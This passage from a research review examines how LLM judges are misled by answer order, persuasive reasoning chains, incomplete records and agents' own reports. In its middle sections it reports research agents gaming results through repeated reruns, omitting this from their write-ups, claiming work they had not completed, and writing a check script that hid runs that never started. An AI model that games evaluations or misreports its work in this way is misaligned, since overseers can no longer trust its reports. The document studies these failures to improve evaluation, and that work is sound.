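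The size of this bias depends on how the evaluator reads the verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, compared two methods on small open models. One extracts the verdict after the judge has written its answer. The other saves time by checking which verdict, such as X or Y, has the higher probability of being the model's first token. The second method forces a choice even when the judge would have begun by reasoning.

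On 924 pairs where the judge would not have opened with a verdict in both orders, it reversed its choice after a swap 90% of the time when forced to choose, compared with 47% when it wrote a response. In 827 of the 829 forced-choice reversals, the judge had picked the first answer both times. Accuracy hardly differed between the methods in most tests, so someone who checks only accuracy could miss this bias toward the first answer.

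An evaluator can reduce order effects by having the judge write its reasoning before its verdict, presenting the answers in both orders, and counting a tie if the verdict reverses. Using both orders doubles the number of calls and gives the judge no new information, but it stops the arbitrary order of the answers from deciding the winner.

### Scores, notes or nothing

When a judge reads a long output in pieces, the safest default is to include facts from earlier pieces in its prompt but leave out its earlier verdicts. In the report on the sleep-tracking app, the prompt for later sections would mention the 120 participants in section 2 but not the score the judge gave that section. An evaluator who wants an overall score can store the section scores outside the prompt and combine them with a program.

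Carrying nothing forward is even better for properties that can be judged from each piece alone, such as grammar or arithmetic. To find structural flaws, the judge needs at least notes on earlier pieces, though its opinion can still affect which facts it writes down. Resending the original text in each prompt avoids this selection, if the budget allows.

Some tasks require showing the judge an earlier verdict, such as checking whether a revision fixed the previous complaints. Following sequential unmasking, the evaluator could have the judge assess the new draft and record its findings, then show it the old complaints and ask it to explain any change. The complaints should describe specific problems and leave out the old score. None of these experiments tests the full procedure with a model, so an evaluator should compare it with showing the judge everything at once, and include some old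 complaints that are known to be wrong.

An evaluator who shows the whole output at once still has to decide where to put the criteria, the source documents and any competing answers. The sections of a report have to stay in order, because shuffling them would change the text. Items without a natural order can be shuffled, and running the judge on several orders shows how much its verdict depends on them. Bounite and Iklassov tried accepting a decision only when the judge reached it in each of three different orders. Contradictory decisions on the same proposal fell from 3–47% to 0–2%, but the judges' decisions differed across the three orders on 5–65% of the proposals, which then had to be decided another way.

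## Outputs that argue for their own correctness

An evaluator can keep an earlier score out of the judge's prompt, but persuasive text inside the output is harder to remove because it may also contain evidence the judge needs. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before its answer, and a research agent ends its run with a paper about what it did. Either can lead a judge to accept a mistake.

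### Showing the judge the reasoning

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had four models answer questions and ten models judge the answers. They used 500 questions from each of four datasets, two of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Each judge worked under two conditions, one with only the question and answer, and one that added the reasoning behind the answer. The judge replied "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without writing any reasoning of its own.

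The table shows how often six of the judges accepted a wrong answer to short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Tu and colleagues report these figures as shares of all answers, and the table converts them to shares of the wrong ones.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers, no reasoning | Qwen3-8B's answers, with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, no reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, with reasoning |
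|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 92% | 34% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 81% | 30% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Qwen3-8B's reasoning made the three weaker judges accept more wrong answers. One question asked who the girl was in Green Day's "21 Guns". Qwen3-8B placed the song on the wrong album, then answered with a supposed fan named Amanda Kessel. The correct answer was Lisa Stelly, but the reasoning after the first mistake was coherent enough to mislead weak judges.

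Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 used the same reasoning to find errors, but they also became stricter. Claude rejected 44% of the correct answers when it saw the reasoning and 9% when it didn't. Its accuracy still rose from 76% to 84%, because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong.

DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled every judge that Tu and colleagues tested on it, including DeepSeek-V3.1 itself. Without the reasoning, GPT-4o declined to accept 83% of the wrong answers, so it had enough knowledge to doubt most of them. With the reasoning, it declined only 13%. Tu and colleagues suspect that the reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong, but they didn't test why it was more persuasive than Qwen3-8B's.

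Judges can accept more incorrect answers when they see the reasoning, even in mathematics, where they can check each step. On a set of 70 correct and 70 incorrect answers to competition problems, Qwen3-8B accepted 37 of the incorrect answers without the reasoning and 59 with it. GPT-4o accepted 1 without the reasoning and 6 with it.

On easier school problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 75% to 95% when it was given the reasoning. But it then accepted 99% of the answers, and 94% of the answers were correct. When a test set has few wrong answers, a judge can seem reliable even if it accepts almost every answer.

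These judges are old and had to answer immediately, so a current model that reasons first may be harder to mislead. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, report that the best recall on errors in policy evaluation papers rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. But a judge could do well on that benchmark and still give too much weight to a good argument for a wrong answer.

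### Interrupting a fluent argument

To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted four irrelevant but true statements into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. In other versions they made some of the statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were correct. The table shows the share of all answers that each judge accepted.

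| Judge | No reasoning | Original reasoning | True statements at the start | True statements at the end | One statement false, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

With the interruption at the start, Qwen3-8B accepted about as many answers as it did without any reasoning. Tu and colleagues conclude that fluency is a large part of what persuades judges. Each inserted sentence reads well by itself, so "coherence" is a more precise term for what the insertion damages. Making statements false lowered acceptance further for most judges, but adding more false statements had no consistent effect.

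Lower acceptance didn't mean better judgment. GPT-4o accepted only 18.4% of the answers when the true statements came first, so it must have rejected at least 59% of the correct ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected nearly all of them. A remark about the Earth's orbit has no bearing on whether an answer about a music video is right, although a judge might reasonably take it as a sign that the output was faulty. The judges were using the condition of the text as evidence about the answer, which can lead them to accept wrong answers as well as reject correct ones.

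An interruption at the start usually lowered acceptance more than the same one at the end. The judges saw the complete reasoning in both cases, so whole-context presentation didn't stop the opening from influencing them more than the ending.

### A record with missing entries

Text that misleads a judge can also come from the evaluator. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) examines judges that check whether an answer cites a document still in force. These judges often get an amendment record, a list of which documents replaced which, but such records are seldom complete.

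The researchers used 48 replacements among RFCs, the numbered documents that specify how the internet works. In 2008, for example, RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821 as the specification of the email protocol SMTP. Each replacement gives one wrong answer and two correct ones, and Shah and colleagues paired it with a third correct answer from a similar pair of documents:

- The fault cites RFC 2821 in answer to a question about, say, 2010.
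- The control cites RFC 5321 for the same date.
- The date control cites RFC 2821 for a date such as 2005, when it was still current.
- The decoy cites an older document that a newer one has updated but not replaced.

The correct answers show which judges rely on shortcuts. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults, about the same rate as the strongest models. But it also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls, so it was flagging nearly every old document regardless of the date in the question.

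In the main experiment, the judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence in the abstracts that announced the replacement. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record. For 24 faults, the record now listed an outdated document as "in force". The table shows how many of these 24 each judge caught, counting a catch only if the judge gave the replacement as its reason.

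| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, although the judges saw the same two texts each time. They passed over nearly all the missed faults without comment. They also did worse when the researchers deleted a different random half of the entries, though the two halves overlapped. With a complete record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, so testing them only that way would not have revealed the problem.

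Although the line "no replacement recorded" was true, the judges missed most of the faults they had caught from the texts. Warning them that the record might omit replacements brought three of the four judges back to about their original level, though Claude's gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The warning worked better than the general instruction to disregard prior scores did when GPT-4.1 marked a summary, possibly because it named a specific defect and the judges could check the texts.

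The false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 objected to 8 of the 48 decoys when it had only the texts, to none when it also had the "in force" record, and to 8 again when the warning was added. The record was right about every decoy, so a judge that weighed it against the texts had no reason to raise more objections. The warning apparently made GPT-5.5 rely on the texts instead of the record, and it made the same mistakes as it had with only the texts.

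Following an incomplete record can still be better than judging from the texts alone. With the record, GPT-5.5 missed 15 of the 24 faults absent from it and made no mistakes on the other faults or the decoys. With only the texts, it missed 2 of 48 faults and objected to 8 of 48 decoys. If faults and decoys are equally common and all mistakes count equally, GPT-5.5 makes fewer mistakes with the record when fewer than about a third of the replacements are missing from it.

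In an extra test, Shah and colleagues let the judge report that the record and the texts conflicted. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults, and the other judges did so three times at most. Some of Gemini's silent misses therefore occurred because the original reply format gave it no way to report a conflict. The option is very easy to add, but a reported conflict has to lead to a further check, because Gemini still didn't identify any of these documents as replaced.

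The experiment covers one collection, in which a new document usually repeats much of the old one's title and abstract. When the titles differed, Claude caught 7 of 15 replacements from the texts alone, and Gemma caught 2. Judges may do worse on contracts, since an amendment can look nothing like the agreement it changes.

### Reports that overstate the work

In these experiments, researchers chose the misleading text that the judge would see, but research agents also produce misleading text unprompted. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way to train language models. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method, developed by humans, that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting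 for running time, and Fable 5's produced no improvement.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a good score by luck. Their transcripts showed that they recognised this effect. In its transcript, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only briefly, and only for some of the measures, while Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods contributed little or closely followed earlier work.

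Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue, so a judge that checked each sentence could have accepted all of them. A judge without the transcripts would have had little reason to suspect the reruns.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared papers with the underlying work on a larger scale. Nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions proposed by scientists who had worked on the originals. The judge, GPT-6 Astra running as an agent, examined each new paper four times, along with its code and logs. A criterion counted as met only if the judge found it met at least three times.

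Of the 135 papers, 114 failed at least one integrity criterion. The most common problems, which often occurred together, were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85), and false claims of completed work (68). Only two papers presented hard-coded numbers as computed results.

Those totals depend on a strict rule that rejected a paper if it failed any one of about 18 integrity criteria. A judge with a 2% chance of wrongly failing a paper on each criterion, independently, would reject about 30% of honest papers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions again under the same criteria, and it passed twice as many as the original judge. Both set-ups ranked the groups of developers in the same order, so the ranking looks more reliable than the pass rate.

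Alfaqeeh and colleagues also examined 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did appear in the agent's files, but they came from a different experiment, measure or run. An obvious automatic check, searching the files for the reported number, accepted 87–95% of these misattributed results, so comparing a claim with the log in this way can make a false claim look confirmed.

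Their own program also checks whether the number's label in the file fits the sentence in the paper. Let C be the set of content words around the number in the paper, and E the set of words that label a matching number in a file. The program scores the match as

s = |C ∩ E| ÷ (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|),

where |C ∩ E| is the number of words the two sets share and |C ∪ E| is the number of different words in both sets together. It then changes the last digits of the reported number to make up to ten decoys, and scores those too. The program certifies a number only if s is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

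One paper reported a half-chain entropy of 0.8749 bits. The program certified the number because a file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", a match that scored 0.38. Another reported result, 0.1000, occurred 24 times in the agent's files. The closest match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the program did not certify the result, and the human annotators agreed that the number had come from the wrong source.

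Annotators confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers that the program certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all the results, and most of the rest were traceable too. An uncertified number needs a closer look and shouldn't count as an error.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the passage from the paper and the three closest matches from the files. The model recognised more of the traceable numbers than the program did, but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. Seeing the claim and the evidence together was evidently not enough to make the judge compare them carefully.

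### Judges that gather their own evidence

GPT-6 Astra could open the files it needed, which makes it an example of what You and colleagues call Agent-as-a-Judge. An ordinary judge maps an output x and a fixed context C to a verdict. An agentic judge starts from the same material, which forms its initial state s₀, and then repeats three operations:

1. It chooses a check aₜ on the basis of what it knows so far, sₜ.
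2. It receives the result of the check, oₜ.
3. It adds the result to its notes, which gives sₜ₊₁.

A judge that bases its verdict on the final state might read in a report on a sleep-tracking app that the second analysis confirmed the first. It might then open the results file, see that the check had failed, and look for a later rerun before objecting.

You and colleagues' definition requires at least one operation that obtains evidence, verifies a particular point or reassesses a judgment in light of another check. Scoring the output five times and taking a vote doesn't qualify. The judge can follow a fixed sequence of checks or decide what to look at next as results come in. The survey groups the methods under tools, planning, memory and collaboration between agents.

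Fetching evidence helps when the text doesn't show the state of the world it describes, such as whether a program runs or a file exists. It also helps when the verdict depends on facts the judge doesn't have, such as the current guidelines for a drug.

You et al. compared five agentic judges with ordinary judges on three benchmarks and found that the agentic judges did not consistently do better. These benchmarks mostly test whether a judge can predict which of two answers people would prefer, which may not require outside evidence. The result is therefore only weak evidence about how well agentic judges detect false reports.

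An agentic judge also reads piece by piece, in an order it chooses. Unlike a judge shown a growing prefix, it can go back to a claim after finding something suspicious, but a persuasive report may still influence which files it opens. The judge can also stop too early, and the files may contain the same mistake as the report, since the agent under evaluation often wrote both.

Lee and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings, but its script launched them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, using the script's list of experiments. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. A judge that compared the paper with this log would have found that they agreed. It had to compare the log with the original plan to discover the omission.

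Evidence that the agent had no part in writing, such as the result of a fresh run of its code, is therefore more useful than another of its summaries. But a tool's output can also be wrong. Shah and colleagues cite a study in which, for every tool tested, agents adopted corrupted outputs more than a third of the time.

Gathering evidence can take much less time than producing the work under review. In Lee and colleagues' study, the agents took 1,943 hours to produce their submissions, and the evaluations took 63 hours.

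### Work first or everything together

When an output may contain a deceptive flaw, one argument is that the judge should see the work before its justification, so that it can form a view before the justification influences it. Sequential unmasking in forensic science follows the same reasoning. The opposing argument is that the judge should see everything, because it can recognise a false account only by comparing that account with the record.

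None of the studies in this section tests either argument directly. Tu and colleagues' comparison comes closest to testing the first. On DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, the judges were far more accurate without the reasoning than with it. However, the two conditions used separate prompts, so no judge gave a verdict and then had the chance to revise it after reading the reasoning. Claude's results on Qwen3-8B's answers also show that a verdict given without the reasoning can be less accurate than one given with it.

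Shah and colleagues varied whether the record was present and how it was labelled, but not its position. They could have asked the judge for a finding from the two texts before showing it the record. On the second argument, Epoch AI's test and *Into the Unknown* show what comparing a paper with the record can uncover, but neither reports how many of the same problems a judge would find from the paper alone.

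Ordinary incremental reveal keeps the original order of a text, so the judge sees the persuasive part before the work itself. A research paper opens with an abstract that states its conclusions, and a reasoning model's argument comes before its answer. To give the judge an independent view of the work, the evaluator has to reorder the material, for example by showing the code and results before the paper.

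The two arguments are compatible, since a judge can assess the work first and compare it with the justification later. An evaluator can do this without risk of anchoring by using two separate prompts, one without the justification and one with it, and accepting an answer only if it passes both. Tu and colleagues' figures put bounds on how this would perform, which hold however the errors in the two conditions overlap. On DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, GPT-4o would accept at most 17% of the wrong answers and reject no more than 10% of the correct ones. On Qwen3-8B's answers, Claude would accept at most 8% of the wrong answers but reject between 44% and 53% of the correct ones. The method is suitable when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than having to recheck a correct one.

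To test directly whether it helps to judge the work before seeing its justification, an experiment could give every judge two calls. Three groups would see everything in the second call but differ in the first, where one would see everything, one only the work, and one only the justification. If judging the work first helps, that group should accept fewer flawed outputs than the group that saw everything twice. A fourth group that never saw the record would show how much the comparison contributes. The outputs should include sound work with equally confident reports, because otherwise a judge that simply rejected more outputs would appear to have improved.
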